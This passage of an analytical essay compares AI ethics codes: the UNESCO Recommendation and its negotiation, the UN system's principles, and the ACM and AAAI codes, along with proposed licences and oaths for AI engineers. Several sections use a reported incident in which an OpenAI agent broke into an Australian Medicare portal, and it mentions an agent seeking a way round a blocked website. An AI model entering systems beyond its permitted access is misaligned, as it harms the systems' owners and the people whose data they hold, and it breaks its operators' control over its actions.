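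Russia and Iran acted together on several points. Both said that protection for whistle-blowers would be meaningless in their countries because their laws have no such category. The committee kept the protection because it thought some countries might treat whistle-blowers as a threat. Both countries also wanted to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights", and Russia wanted to delete the nearby words on local customs and religious traditions. The other delegations regarded the passage as a delicate balance between human rights and social diversity and left it unchanged.

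Some of the disagreements did not follow the divide between democracies and authoritarian states. Russia, for example, worried that the paragraph on teaching materials for AI ethics would exclude minorities unless it mentioned "minority languages". Japan had doubts about the rule that states should not give AI systems legal personality, the status that allows a company to own property and be sued. It said there was no international consensus and that the question might matter in future. The rule, which the experts had included since May 2020, had strong support and stayed in the text.

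Britain asked for the source of paragraph 23, on the value of living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The source was Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people become fully human through their relations with others. The report quotes one translation, "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am". In the experts' drafts, every human belongs to a greater whole that is "diminished when others are diminished in any way". In the final text, the whole "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive". The new wording is more cheerful but loses some of the original claim that harm to one person is harm to everyone. The rapporteur did not connect the change with Britain's question. The final paragraph doesn't name Ubuntu, so most readers will not know that the idea comes from African philosophy.

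### How the compromises worked

The political scientist Michal Natorski studied these negotiations through written positions and recordings of the debates in *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024). Natorski describes governments with a range of "liberal" and "sovereignist" preferences. Roughly, liberal governments prioritize individual rights, and sovereignist ones prioritize each state's freedom to run its own affairs. Natorski draws on Luc Boltanski, a French sociologist who studied how people in a dispute justify themselves to one another, and attributes the agreement to two kinds of compromise.

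Natorski calls one of them "structural normative hybridity", meaning that the document as a whole combines norms from different traditions so that each side can find its own principles in it. The paragraph on data seems to be an example. It requires respect for both international law and national sovereignty. Sovereignist governments can cite the permission it gives states to regulate data passing through their territory, and liberal governments can cite the condition that states respect privacy when they do.

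The other is "situated normative ambiguity", meaning that delegates settled particular disputes with words that each side could read in its own way. "Any other grounds" fits this description. A government that wants to protect gay people can say that the phrase includes them, and one that does not can say that the text never mentions them. Natorski describes such agreements as fragile. The disagreement remains and will come back as soon as somebody has to apply the words to a case.

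These two ideas don't explain every outcome. Russia and Iran lost the dispute over whistle-blowers without a mixture of norms or an ambiguous phrase to accommodate them, and the rapporteur noted their concern. The report describes some proposals as "rejected by consensus" when the government behind them still disagreed. Consensus in these talks meant only that nobody held up the text.

In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) argues that states remain the decisive decision-makers in soft law on AI, however many other groups take part. The UNESCO talks mostly support this, since observers could speak in 2021 but only governments could decide. But in the summer of 2020, 24 people whom no government could instruct had removed the wording on catastrophe and written the sentence on sharing code. Governments could have reversed either choice, but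 negotiators with 300 amendments and a deadline are likely to leave most of a draft unchanged, so whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence.

Global Partners Digital (GPD), which works on human rights and digital policy, commented on the earlier drafts and assessed the final one in *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021). It thought the final draft handled human rights better. Earlier drafts had suggested that ethics could fill gaps in human rights law, whereas in the final one ethics mostly supplements the law. GPD also welcomed the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance.

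GPD's main complaint was that the text does not define vague terms such as "ethical values" or "just" societies, so governments can interpret them as they like, possibly in ways that conflict with their duties under human rights law. GPD also found the rule on human oversight too weak. The final text reads, "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". GPD wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. That would cover the refusal of a visa or benefit claim, which can seriously harm someone even when their life is not at risk.

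### The price of near-universal consent

The Recommendation was acceptable to 193 governments even though it contains provisions that some of them disliked. Whistle-blower protection, the precedence of human rights and the sentence on sharing code all stayed in over the objections of named governments.

In return, those governments got a text that doesn't bind them. When Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to mention domestic legislation, a large majority answered that this was unnecessary in a non-binding document. In the last major discussion, on the role of companies, delegates argued against weakening the wording too much because they had just added "on a voluntary basis" to the previous paragraph. The wording was still weakened between the September draft, which asked states to "ensure assumption of responsibilities" by companies and others, and the final text, which asks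 states to "engage" them so that they play "their respective roles".

The main thing states gave up to reach agreement was legal force, and the second was probably precision. Only parts of the Recommendation are specific enough to use. Officials can tell whether their country has given an AI system legal personality, but they would have much more trouble deciding whether the country's cameras amount to mass surveillance. The process is also only weak evidence that governments could agree on a binding version. Russia and Singapore could accept having their concerns noted because they were free to ignore the document. If it had been a treaty, they would have had good reason to insist on different wording or refuse to sign.

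The 193 states' consent was also weaker than it appears, because nearly half of them had not helped negotiate the text in committee. Governments from 102 member states took part in the committee's meetings, and 70 countries sent experts to the extra consultations where most of the bargaining took place. The United States, home to several frontier developers, was not a member of UNESCO at the time and attended only as an observer. For a code about frontier AI, its consent would have mattered more than that of most states that agreed.

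Wide membership had benefits, however. Japan's ambassador told the General Conference that UNESCO's work was valuable because many developing countries belong to it, and the briefing from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the Recommendation as important for including Africa and small island states in a world that uses AI. Those countries have had little say in most discussions of AI ethics, and they would have no particular reason to respect a code agreed by a dozen rich governments, even if it were more precise.

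The experts removed the wording on catastrophe before the bargaining started, so its absence was not a concession made to reach agreement. Nobody knows whether all of UNESCO's members would have accepted it. Some governments later accepted similar wording. In the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which Natorski quotes, they warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from general-purpose AI.

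## What the UNESCO Recommendation requires, and the UN principles built on it

The Recommendation covers subjects from human dignity to toy robots. UNESCO addresses it to governments and also offers it as guidance to all "AI actors", meaning anyone who takes part in any stage of an AI system's life, from research to disposal. These include programmers, investors and people who use chatbots.

### From four values to eleven policy areas

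The Recommendation has three layers. The top layer is four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make the values more concrete. They cover proportionality and doing no harm, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and explainability, responsibility, public awareness, and governance that involves many groups and adapts as the technology changes.

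More than half of the Recommendation's paragraphs are in its bottom layer, which mostly sets out what ministries should do in eleven policy areas. These are ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy and labour, and health.

Energy use shows how the layers connect. The value is a flourishing environment, and the matching principle is sustainability, under which people should keep assessing AI's effects on the planet. Under paragraph 86, in the policy area, states should make sure that developers favour methods that need less data and energy, and nobody should use AI where the damage to the environment is disproportionate. If there is no good evidence that a system will do what its makers intend, or that its safeguards justify using it, "the precautionary principle must be favoured",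 so doubt is a reason not to go ahead. This is one of the strictest rules in the Recommendation, but oddly it is in the chapter on the environment, and the principle on safety has nothing as strict.

Paragraph 11 of UNESCO's Recommendation sets out what to do when principles conflict. Suppose a lab discovers that its new model can write effective attack code. Publishing the details would serve transparency but could weaken security. Under paragraph 11, the lab should assess the context, keep its response proportionate, consult a broad range of people and respect human rights. Any limit on a human right must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

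Human rights are therefore a minimum, and everything beyond them is open to argument. Two labs could both follow paragraph 11 in good faith, and one might publish while the other stayed silent. Some of this leeway is unavoidable, because always ranking transparency above security, or the reverse, would give terrible results in some cases. But when a lab says it followed paragraph 11, nobody can tell from its decision alone whether it did.

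### The clauses on safety

In its two-sentence principle on safety and security, UNESCO defines safety risks as "unwanted harms" and security risks as vulnerabilities to attack, and calls for people to avoid, prevent and eliminate both. This broad sense of safety includes harms to ecosystems and covers harms whatever their cause, so harm from a loss of human control would count.

The sentence on how to achieve safety is much narrower. UNESCO expects safe AI to come from better access to good training data, with protection for privacy. That emphasis was reasonable in 2021, when many of the best-known failures, such as face recognition that worked badly on dark skin, came at least partly from poor data. But it has little relevance to an agent that looks for a way round a blocked website.

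Under paragraph 26, humans should make the final decision where life and death are at stake or the effects would be hard to reverse. Paragraph 36 is slightly weaker, because it reserves life-and-death decisions for humans only "as a rule". A car that brakes by itself when its driver has fainted seems to break paragraph 26, but a government could call it an exception under paragraph 36, and most people would want it to. UNESCO gives no test for exceptions, so a defence ministry could also claim one for a weapon that fires without anyone's approval, if it accepted that the Recommendation applied to weapons at all.

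The clauses on responsibility are clearer. Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that it is always possible to trace ethical and legal responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company. Under paragraph 68, states should not give AI systems legal personality, so a company could not set up its agent as a separate legal person and leave it with the debts. Together these clauses mean that some human or organisation must answer for any harm, but they don't specify which one. If a hospital misdiagnoses patients with a vendor's software, and the vendor built it on another company's model, all three may share responsibility "corresponding to their role", and a court would have to work out the shares.

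Paragraph 64 calls for testable international standards, which makes it the most promising clause for anyone who wants rules an inspector can use. UNESCO set no safety levels itself, so the clause's value depends entirely on the standards other bodies write.

The breach in the Medicare portal case was a failure of safety under these clauses. OpenAI's model was for internal use only, but the Recommendation's scope includes research and development, so it covered the model. Responsibility is easy to trace to OpenAI. The American government is also partly responsible, because paragraph 42 gives states responsibilities for AI actors "within their effective territory and control". Australia could also cite paragraphs 54 and 55, under which states should investigate harms and provide for redress across borders.

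The Recommendation is much less helpful on the rest of the incident. Under paragraph 51, developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before releasing them on the market, but this model was never meant for the market and did its damage before any release. UNESCO also does not ask developers to tell the victims of an incident, let alone set a deadline for doing so. OpenAI does not appear to have broken any clause by taking 83 days to send its email.

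### A city considers face recognition

Paragraph 26 also sets three conditions that anyone choosing to use an AI system must meet. The method must be appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim. It must not violate human rights or the Recommendation's basic values. It must also suit the context and have "rigorous scientific foundations".

Suppose a city wants to scan faces at its main railway station to find 500 people the police suspect of violent crimes. In this invented example, 100,000 people pass through each day, and five of them are among the 500. The system recognises four of the five, but it also wrongly flags one innocent passenger in 10,000, or ten a day. The police therefore get 14 alerts a day, ten of them false.

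**Proportionality.** Catching violent criminals is a legitimate aim, but the city would scan 25,000 faces for every suspect it finds, so it should consider alternatives. It could turn the system on only when police have good reason to think a suspect is on the way to the station, or use the software only to compare images from crime scenes with the list. If either option would catch nearly as many suspects, scanning everybody all day is disproportionate.

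Scanning limits the right to privacy, and paragraph 11 requires a lawful basis for any such limit. A city whose laws don't authorise the scanning fails this requirement, however many suspects it might catch. A city would also have to consider what else the cameras could reveal, such as who travelled to a protest.

**Context and science.** The supplier's accuracy figures may come from well-lit photographs of people looking straight at the camera. The city needs figures from its own station, broken down by passenger group. If an ethnic minority makes up 20,000 of the daily passengers and accounts for five of the ten false alerts, its members face a one in 4,000 risk of a false alert on each trip, compared with one in 16,000 for everybody else. The system would be four times as likely to send the police after an innocent member of the minority as after any other innocent passenger, which also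 conflicts with the principle of fairness.

Even a system that passes all three parts must not be used for mass surveillance. Scanning 100,000 people to find five looks like mass surveillance to many people, but the city could reply that it deletes every unmatched face within a second and that surveillance means keeping records. UNESCO's text has no definition that would settle the argument. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, welcomed the clause on mass surveillance in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) as language that was "sorely missing" from the European Union's draft AI law.

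On the most natural reading, permanent live scanning fails the test, and matching images from crime scenes could pass. But the city applies the test to itself, and another careful city might decide differently. The test is probably most useful before a purchase, because officials have to ask about alternatives, legal authority and error rates while they can still decide against buying.

### What governments have done since 2021

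Under paragraph 131, states monitor their own progress "according to their specific conditions". Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's head, said the agency would ask states to report regularly, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. UNESCO also promised two tools and launched both in Prague on 13 December 2022.

The readiness assessment examines a country, and UNESCO and that country's government divide the work. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* explains that UNESCO staff, advised by a group of experts, turned the Recommendation's broad headings into more concrete indicators. The headings include law, education, the economy, infrastructure and culture.

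The ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system, such as the one at the railway station. Under paragraphs 50 to 53, the city would identify the system's effects on human rights, especially those of vulnerable people, and on workers and the environment. It would let citizens take part, include an outside review and publish the results "where appropriate". It would then keep monitoring the system in use.

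By 2025, UNESCO had worked on readiness assessments and action plans with nearly 60 countries, a little under a third of its members, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. That count includes work in progress as well as finished reports. Bangladesh's report, UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), followed in November 2025. India launched its own at an international AI summit in 2026 after consulting more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

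These reports are closer to voluntary check-ups than to inspections. UNESCO developed India's report with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. In El Salvador it worked with the national AI agency, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. Officials who helped with an assessment may be more willing to act on it. But a finished assessment shows only that a government took part. It can record that a country has a data protection law even if the police ignore that law.

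Most of the nearly 60 countries are in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. That makes sense for a tool meant for governments that want help, and the tool may be the most useful thing to come out of the Recommendation so far. But the follow-up has therefore been most active in places with little frontier AI. UNESCO has complained that a handful of firms in a few countries dominate the AI business.

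### The letter from eight companies

UNESCO also approached companies directly. At its forum in Kranj, Slovenia, in February 2024, eight signed an agreement to apply the Recommendation's values and principles when they design and deploy AI. They were Microsoft, Salesforce, Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Telefónica, INNIT and GSMA, an association of mobile phone operators. They agreed to look for harmful effects of their systems, to act in time to prevent or repair them, and to test systems before release and watch for risks afterwards.

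The last of these promises addresses the right problem, since many risks appear only in use. Signatures from mobile phone operators and card companies are worth having, because these companies can do a lot of harm with a biased credit or fraud model. But OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not sign, so the agreement does very little about the most capable models. It also has no inspector and no penalties, so a signatory that neglected its promises would mainly risk embarrassment.

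UNESCO has since found gaps in how companies in general govern AI. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* summarises a UNESCO report in which 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. The report also found that companies were sidelining human rights and the environment when managing AI risks. UNESCO's remedy is the AI Company Data Initiative, through which companies compare their practices with the Recommendation and investors get information they can compare across firms. Investors can respond by selling their shares, an option UNESCO doesn't have.

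### The United States leaves again

The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and rejoined in July 2023, so 193 states adopted the Recommendation but newer documents often list 194 members. In July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026. It is still a member in early December 2026. The State Department's stated reasons were UNESCO's social and cultural causes, its focus on the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine; they did not include AI ethics.

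The American withdrawal from UNESCO has almost no legal effect on the Recommendation, because the text isn't binding. American cities and companies can still use it, and Microsoft remains a signatory to the 2024 agreement. But UNESCO will lose a member that pays about 8% of its budget, which will probably hurt a programme that depends on staff visiting dozens of countries.

The larger loss is a modest form of accountability. UNESCO's constitution requires members to report on what they have done about its recommendations. From January this will no longer apply to the American government, which has the most control over OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. If another American company's agent breaks into a foreign health portal in 2027, the victim will still be able to quote paragraph 54 on redress across borders to the American government, but that government will have left UNESCO.

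### Why the UN wrote a code for its own agencies

UN agencies write rules about AI and also use it. They reported 406 AI projects in 2023 and 729 in 2024, according to ITU, although some of the increase may come from better reporting. The projects cover areas including humanitarian work, climate modelling and education.

These agencies have good reason to adopt their own code, because the UN has broad immunity from national courts. Someone whom an agency treats unfairly usually can't sue it as they could sue a bank or a ministry. A refugee who loses food aid because of a bad prediction may be able to appeal only to the agency's own complaints office. Internal rules therefore matter more at the UN than at an organisation that courts can also hold to account.

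Most of the Recommendation is about what laws and policies governments should adopt, so it needed some adaptation first. A working group of nearly 50 UN bodies turned it into principles for the agencies' own use of AI, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Artificial intelligence*. The board brings together the heads of the UN's organisations under the Secretary-General. UNESCO and the technology office of the UN Secretariat led the drafting, according to the board's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System* (2022).

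A committee of senior officials considered the draft in July 2022 (UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2022). The board endorsed it that September, ten months after states had adopted the Recommendation. The speed isn't surprising, because officials were adapting an existing text and governments did not have to negotiate it again.

### What the UN kept, changed and dropped

Both documents have ten principles, and seven of UNESCO's appear in the UN's list with new wording. The UN split UNESCO's principle of proportionality and doing no harm into two, dropped the one on public awareness, and replaced the one on governance with "inclusion and participation". The table compares the points that matter most for safety.

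| Subject | UNESCO, 2021 | UN principles, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Governments | UN organisations |
| Life-and-death decisions | As a rule, humans should keep them | As a rule, humans must keep them, along with other decisions that affect fundamental human rights |
| Overriding a system | No explicit requirement | Humans must be able to override its decisions |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Nobody should use AI for either | No such sentence |
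| Legal personality for AI | States should not grant it | No such rule |
| Testable safety standards | States and others should develop them | No such rule |

Some of the omissions are harmless. A UN agency can't grant legal personality to anything, so it doesn't need a rule against it. The missing sentence on mass surveillance is harder to excuse, since some agencies hold fingerprints and iris scans of millions of refugees. The principles on privacy and proportionality would still count against most abuses, but without a plain prohibition, an official would have to argue that a particular use violates them.

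The UN's text is stronger than UNESCO's on human control. Staff must be able to decide whether, when and how to use a system, and to override its decisions. The rule on life-and-death decisions now also covers other decisions that affect people's fundamental rights. Global Partners Digital had wanted something close to this from UNESCO in 2021, and within about a year a group of officials extended that protection to the UN's own clients. This was probably easier because they were making rules for their own offices, not for the police forces of 193 countries.

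A right to override an AI system does little good if staff don't have time to use it. Suppose a refugee agency receives 10,000 applications for cash aid. A model scores them, and 20 staff have five working days to make the final decisions. Each person has to decide 100 applications a day, which leaves just under five minutes for each. They can check a name and a family size in that time, but they can't phone the family or work out why the model gave a low score, so they will probably accept the score nearly every time. The agency would comply with the wording of the override rule, but the model would in practice decide who gets the money. To address this, the rule would need a number in it, such as a minimum time per case or a check on how often staff disagree with the model.

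### The 2024 model policy

Generative AI, such as chatbots, spread through offices soon after the board endorsed the principles. In October 2023 two of the board's committees agreed to set up a task force on the UN's own use of AI. The task force was to write a common framework of rules and find ways for agencies to share technical skills, which might include a generative AI platform for the whole UN. It produced a framework for a model policy on the responsible use of AI, for agencies to adapt into their own policies.

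The framework for a model policy is far from being a rule, because the board coordinates UN agencies but cannot command them. The agencies have their own governing bodies, budgets and regulations. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024), which the task force wrote for the same meeting in October 2024, describes this decentralised structure as a challenge. It warns that agencies could duplicate each other's work and miss chances to negotiate jointly with suppliers.

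Agencies had already started to make their own tools. The UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, developed criteria for judging the risks of commercial AI products, and technology staff from several agencies wrote a questionnaire for choosing between possible uses of AI. These tools help officials with everyday decisions, such as which of two chatbots to buy, more than the ten principles do, because a list of risks to check is easier to apply than a principle about doing no harm.

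### Whether the agencies comply

Agencies have welcomed the principles. The World Food Programme (WFP, 2022) called them "groundbreaking" and said they would give greater certainty that AI serves the people it works for. Some staff have used them to design products. The International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO, 2024) lists them first among the foundations of AnswerMate, a chatbot that answers questions about the centre's internal rules. Its safeguards include a notice about the chatbot's limits, password access and monitoring by the people responsible for each document. These are sensible, but AnswerMate is an easy case, because a wrong answer about something like travel policy would probably do little harm.

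A better test would be a system that affects people outside the office. The UN's mission in Afghanistan and its development programme hired two consultants from the Dutch defence ministry to build a model that predicts how vulnerable people are in different parts of the country. *Evaluation of Digital Transformation in the United Nations Secretariat* (2026), by the UN's internal oversight office (OIOS), presents this as a way to make up for a shortage of skills. If officials use such predictions to decide where to send aid, a mistake could leave a district without it.

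The evaluation covers 41 parts of the Secretariat from 2020 to mid-2025. It examines digital technology in general rather than compliance with the AI principles, but some of its findings are relevant to them. Only a third of the staff surveyed agreed that digital tools took accessibility into account, a poor result for an organisation committed to inclusion. Most projects had no structured performance indicators, without which a manager can't easily tell whether a system is doing harm.

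The evaluators also asked staff which document was most relevant to digital transformation, and 36% did not know. This suggests that high-level papers are slow to reach the people who build things. It doesn't show that staff are ignorant of the principles, because the question wasn't about AI ethics and the Secretariat has no single document on digital transformation. OIOS found that many projects came from small groups of enthusiasts, so a code would need to reach them.

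The evaluators classed only 1.5% of the 1,217 digital projects they counted, or about 18, as AI-assisted. The figure for the whole UN system, 729, is much higher partly because it includes the specialised agencies, and partly because the evaluators sorted projects by their main purpose, so they could have classed a forecasting tool that used AI as data analysis.

The number of codes inside the UN has grown. In 2025 the network of UN evaluation offices approved a document with five ethical principles for using AI in evaluations (UNEG (2025)). AnswerMate's designers cite an "AI manifesto" alongside the UN's ten principles. Evaluators have particular problems, such as protecting the people they interview, that a general code can't cover in detail, so having several codes needn't be a failure. But it counts somewhat against the hope that one code could replace all the others, because UN organisations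 share the culture of a common employer and have no commercial rivalry, and their staff still wanted more than one.

The working group that drafted the principles finished its mandate in October 2025, but the UN's Joint Inspection Unit could check compliance. It reviews organisations across the UN system and tracks what happens to its recommendations. From 2017 to 2024, the organisations accepted 86% of its recommendations on control and compliance, and by January 2026 they had implemented 79% of those they accepted (Joint Inspection Unit, 2026). A review of how agencies apply the AI principles would therefore have a good chance of leading to changes. The unit's 2026 programme lists six reviews, including one on digital transformation, but none has AI in its title.

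## The ACM code and the idea of an AI profession

A professional code, unlike UNESCO's Recommendation and the UN's principles, applies to individuals in a line of work, whoever employs them. The best-known one in computing is from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of researchers and practitioners that has had an ethical code since 1966, according to ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update*. The current version, from 2018, covers some things UNESCO left out, such as telling people about a breach. But ACM has little power over anyone who ignores the code, so some people want AI developers to need a licence, as doctors do.

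### How ACM rewrote its code

ACM had last updated its code in 1992, when the web was new. The society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, introduced the first new draft in December 2016. Its article *Making a Positive Impact* explains that many recent questions to ACM's ethics committee had been about AI, machine learning and robotics. The committee organised an international task force led by Don Gotterbarn, a specialist in computing ethics. The task force published three drafts for comment, held workshops, surveyed members and replied in print to many of the suggestions. ACM's Council adopted the final text on 22 June 2018.

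Several of the clauses that matter for AI safety became stricter along the way.

| Subject | Draft 1, December 2016 | Draft 3, open until February 2018 | Final text, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks to report (1.2) | Those that might cause "serious personal or social harm" | Those that might cause harm | As in draft 3 |
| Systems that learn (2.5) | Nothing | "Extraordinary care" with "self-changing systems" | "Extraordinary care" with "machine learning systems" |
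| Systems with unpredictable risks (2.5) | Nothing | Reassess them often or do not deploy them | As in draft 3 |
| Missing standards of care (3.7) | There "may be a duty" to develop one | There is a duty to ensure that someone develops them | As in draft 3 |
| Penalty for a breach (4.2) | Loss of membership | Penalties up to loss of membership | A range of penalties, listed in a separate policy |

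Some commenters asked for principles specifically about AI. Communications of the ACM reported alongside the second draft that the task force refused because it wanted a code for everybody in computing and thought that supporting material would be easier to update. That draft introduced the phrase "self-changing systems". By June 2018 the task force had replaced it with the name of a specific technology, "machine learning systems".

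Other commenters thought the "Avoid harm" principle was inconsistent with military and police work, where some systems are supposed to do harm. *ACM Code of Ethics*, which accompanied the third draft in Communications of the ACM, explains that the task force responded by distinguishing more sharply between intended and unintended harm. Under the final text, people who intend a system to do harm must ensure that the harm is ethically justified. A member can therefore work on an autonomous weapon without breaking the Code, provided the harm it is meant to do is ethically justified.

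The task force also had to defend using "should" 76 times and "must" three times in the third draft. The drafters argued that principles can conflict, and that a person who "must" follow two incompatible principles breaks the Code whatever they do. The final text still mostly uses "should", but issues that might result in major risk "must be reported to appropriate parties".

### The clauses on risk

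Principle 1.2 of the ACM code (2018) gives computing professionals a duty to report any signs of risks that might result in harm. If their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. Professionals should assess the situation carefully first, because a careless report can also do harm. Dropping the word "serious" made the duty broader but not obviously more useful. Almost any chatbot might harm somebody, so an engineer who took the principle literally would have to report almost all of them. Engineers still have to decide which risks are bad enough to report.

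Principle 2.5 requires thorough evaluation of systems and their effects. Under its strongest sentence, a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". That description fits frontier models. An inspector could check part of this requirement by asking for the reassessment dates. However, the principle sets no level of risk at which deployment must stop. A developer could test a model every week, find it slightly more dangerous each time, and still comply with the reassessment requirement, though probably not with principle 1.2.

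Principle 3.7 covers systems that become part of society's infrastructure, for example in government, healthcare or education. Leaders of the organisations responsible should monitor how far society depends on these systems, since their responsibilities may change as use grows. Where no suitable standard of care exists, computing professionals have a duty to ensure that someone develops one. This is hard for an individual engineer, but it gives the profession a reason to write technical standards.

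The Code fits the Medicare portal case better than UNESCO's Recommendation does. Under principle 2.8, professionals should not enter another organisation's system without good reason to believe that the owner would allow it or that the public good demands it. A system being open to the public isn't reason enough. The agent was not a professional, but the people who gave it internet access were still responsible for evaluating its risks and limiting unintended harm.

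Principle 2.9 calls for notifying the parties affected by a data breach "in a timely and clear manner". The drafters probably had in mind a company whose own database leaks, not one whose agent breaks into somebody else's server, but few professionals would call OpenAI's delay in telling Services Australia timely. The Code sets no deadline, but it does provide a standard for criticising the company.

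### What ACM can do to a member

A person who suspects a member of breaking the Code can file a complaint, normally within 180 days. Under ACM's enforcement procedures of August 2022, the chair of the ethics committee decides whether to pursue it, and can also open a case without a complaint. ACM then interviews people and collects documents, and tries to finish within six months. A member who rejects the proposed penalty can get a hearing before the ACM Council, which can impose a penalty only if three quarters of all its members vote for it. The procedures also allow a hearing before a panel of three. ACM has since updated its enforcement policy, and appeals now go to an ACM committee whose decision is final.

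The penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM. SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on how people use computers, adds that offenders can lose their senior membership grade or their eligibility for awards, in some cases for life.

According to Communications of the ACM, ACM receives five to ten complaints under the Code each year, of which two to five are within its scope and have enough evidence to investigate. These numbers are small for a worldwide profession, probably because people with a grievance against a software company don't think of writing to ACM, though it could also be that members behave well. The proceedings are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any case has involved an unsafe AI system.

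The Medicare breach would have been difficult to bring before ACM. A complaint would have to name a person, and the public does not know who configured the agent or whether they belong to ACM. By the time Albanese announced the breach, 97 of the 180 days had passed. ACM can also decline or postpone a complaint if another organisation has a greater interest in it or a government is investigating, as is likely with any serious AI incident.

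Expulsion from ACM doesn't stop anyone from working in AI, because AI jobs don't require membership. A doctor who loses their licence, by contrast, can't legally treat patients. A publishing ban could seriously damage a university researcher's career, but an engineer at a frontier company may not need to publish. The Australian Computer Society's *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints* describes a similar system, in which anyone can complain about a member and a disciplinary committee can impose sanctions.

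### The AAAI's version and later changes

The AAAI, the association of AI researchers, adopted its adaptation of the Code on 28 January 2019, seven months after ACM adopted the original. The adaptation mostly replaces "computing professional" with "AI professional". It has the same clauses on harm, evaluation and infrastructure, and its penalties include suspension and expulsion. It adds no rules on matters specific to AI, such as human override or systems that deceive their users.

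Privacy is one of the few substantive differences between the two codes. Under the ACM code, professionals should use personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, whereas under the AAAI code they should use it in accordance with the applicable law. In a country with weak privacy law, an engineer could therefore follow the AAAI's rule while doing something ACM's prohibits. The AAAI did keep other safeguards, such as informed consent to automatic data collection.

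Neither association appears to have revised its code in 2025 or 2026. Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*, for the year to June 2024, mentions a presidential task force on the ACM code and continuing work on the code's role in AI ethics. The British-based Institution of Civil Engineers, by contrast, overhauled its code in April 2026, partly because of the rise of AI (ICE, 2026). Programmers still apply ACM's 2018 code to new problems. For example, *On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation* (Lee, 2026) applies it to AI tools that write software.

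IFIP, an international federation of computing societies, has adopted the ACM code as its own. In 2024, ACM was discussing adoption with BCS, the British computing society, and working with UNESCO on using the code in a framework for AI accountability. This is modest evidence for premise 3, because several organisations have accepted a fairly specific text without negotiation among governments. It is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement, because Wolf reports that 18 of the ethics committee's 21 members were based in the United States and the other three in Europe.

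### Licences and oaths

Hendrix (2024) reports in *A Hippocratic Oath for AI?* that Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants AI developers to have a framework of professional ethics like medicine's. She proposes requiring engineers who build commercial AI products to hold a licence, and making the profession responsible for setting technical standards and disciplining its members. This would be binding law, since only a state can stop unlicensed people from practising.

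A licence would make it harder for a company to get around an engineer's ethical objections. Suppose a manager needs one of ten engineers to approve a risky release, and each has an 80% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the manager has an 89% chance of getting an approval. If the threat of losing a licence raises each engineer's chance of refusing to 98%, the manager's chance falls to 18%. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but individual objections are weak protection when an employer can keep asking until somebody agrees.

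Nikolaos Siafakas, a professor of thoracic medicine at the University of Crete, proposes an oath for AI scientists in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021). Students would take it at graduation or when they receive a licence. They would swear to make AI beneficial and safe, to declare conflicts of interest and never to develop autonomous weapons. They would also promise to prevent misconduct even at the risk of their lives, and to use AI to improve space travel.

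Earlier proposals for scientists' oaths, including one from the philosopher Karl Popper, did not catch on. Siafakas thinks this may be because they came after scientists had already built nuclear weapons, whereas an oath for AI could come before the worst dangers. That argument was stronger in 2021 than it is now. He says he believes people who take an oath will probably keep it, but he offers no direct test. An experiment found no measurable effect of the ACM code on developers' decisions, though swearing an oath in front of one's family may be more memorable than reading a code.

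The surgeon Dana Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath*, an essay for *Time*, proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. She had the idea at her son's medical school ceremony. Her most important promise for safety is not to create tools "that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed". An engineer who made this promise could not easily work on a model that anyone can download, because the company can't recall the copies. Many people regard open models as a public good and would refuse to take the oath.

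The idea keeps recurring, most recently in Thompson's *It's time tech professionals had a standard to adhere to* (2026). There is already an oath for computing graduates, the Pledge of the Computing Professional, which ACM's ethics committee endorses.

An oath without a licence has the same weakness as the ACM code, because nothing happens to people who break it. Siafakas lists losing the right to work in AI among the penalties, but someone would first have to create a licence that could be taken away. He admits that an oath would not solve every problem, and that the Hippocratic Oath did not prevent Nazi medical atrocities or the Tuskegee syphilis study. He therefore also wants ethics committees, regulators with influence over research funding, and possibly a treaty enforced by a world court.

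### Whether AI can be a profession

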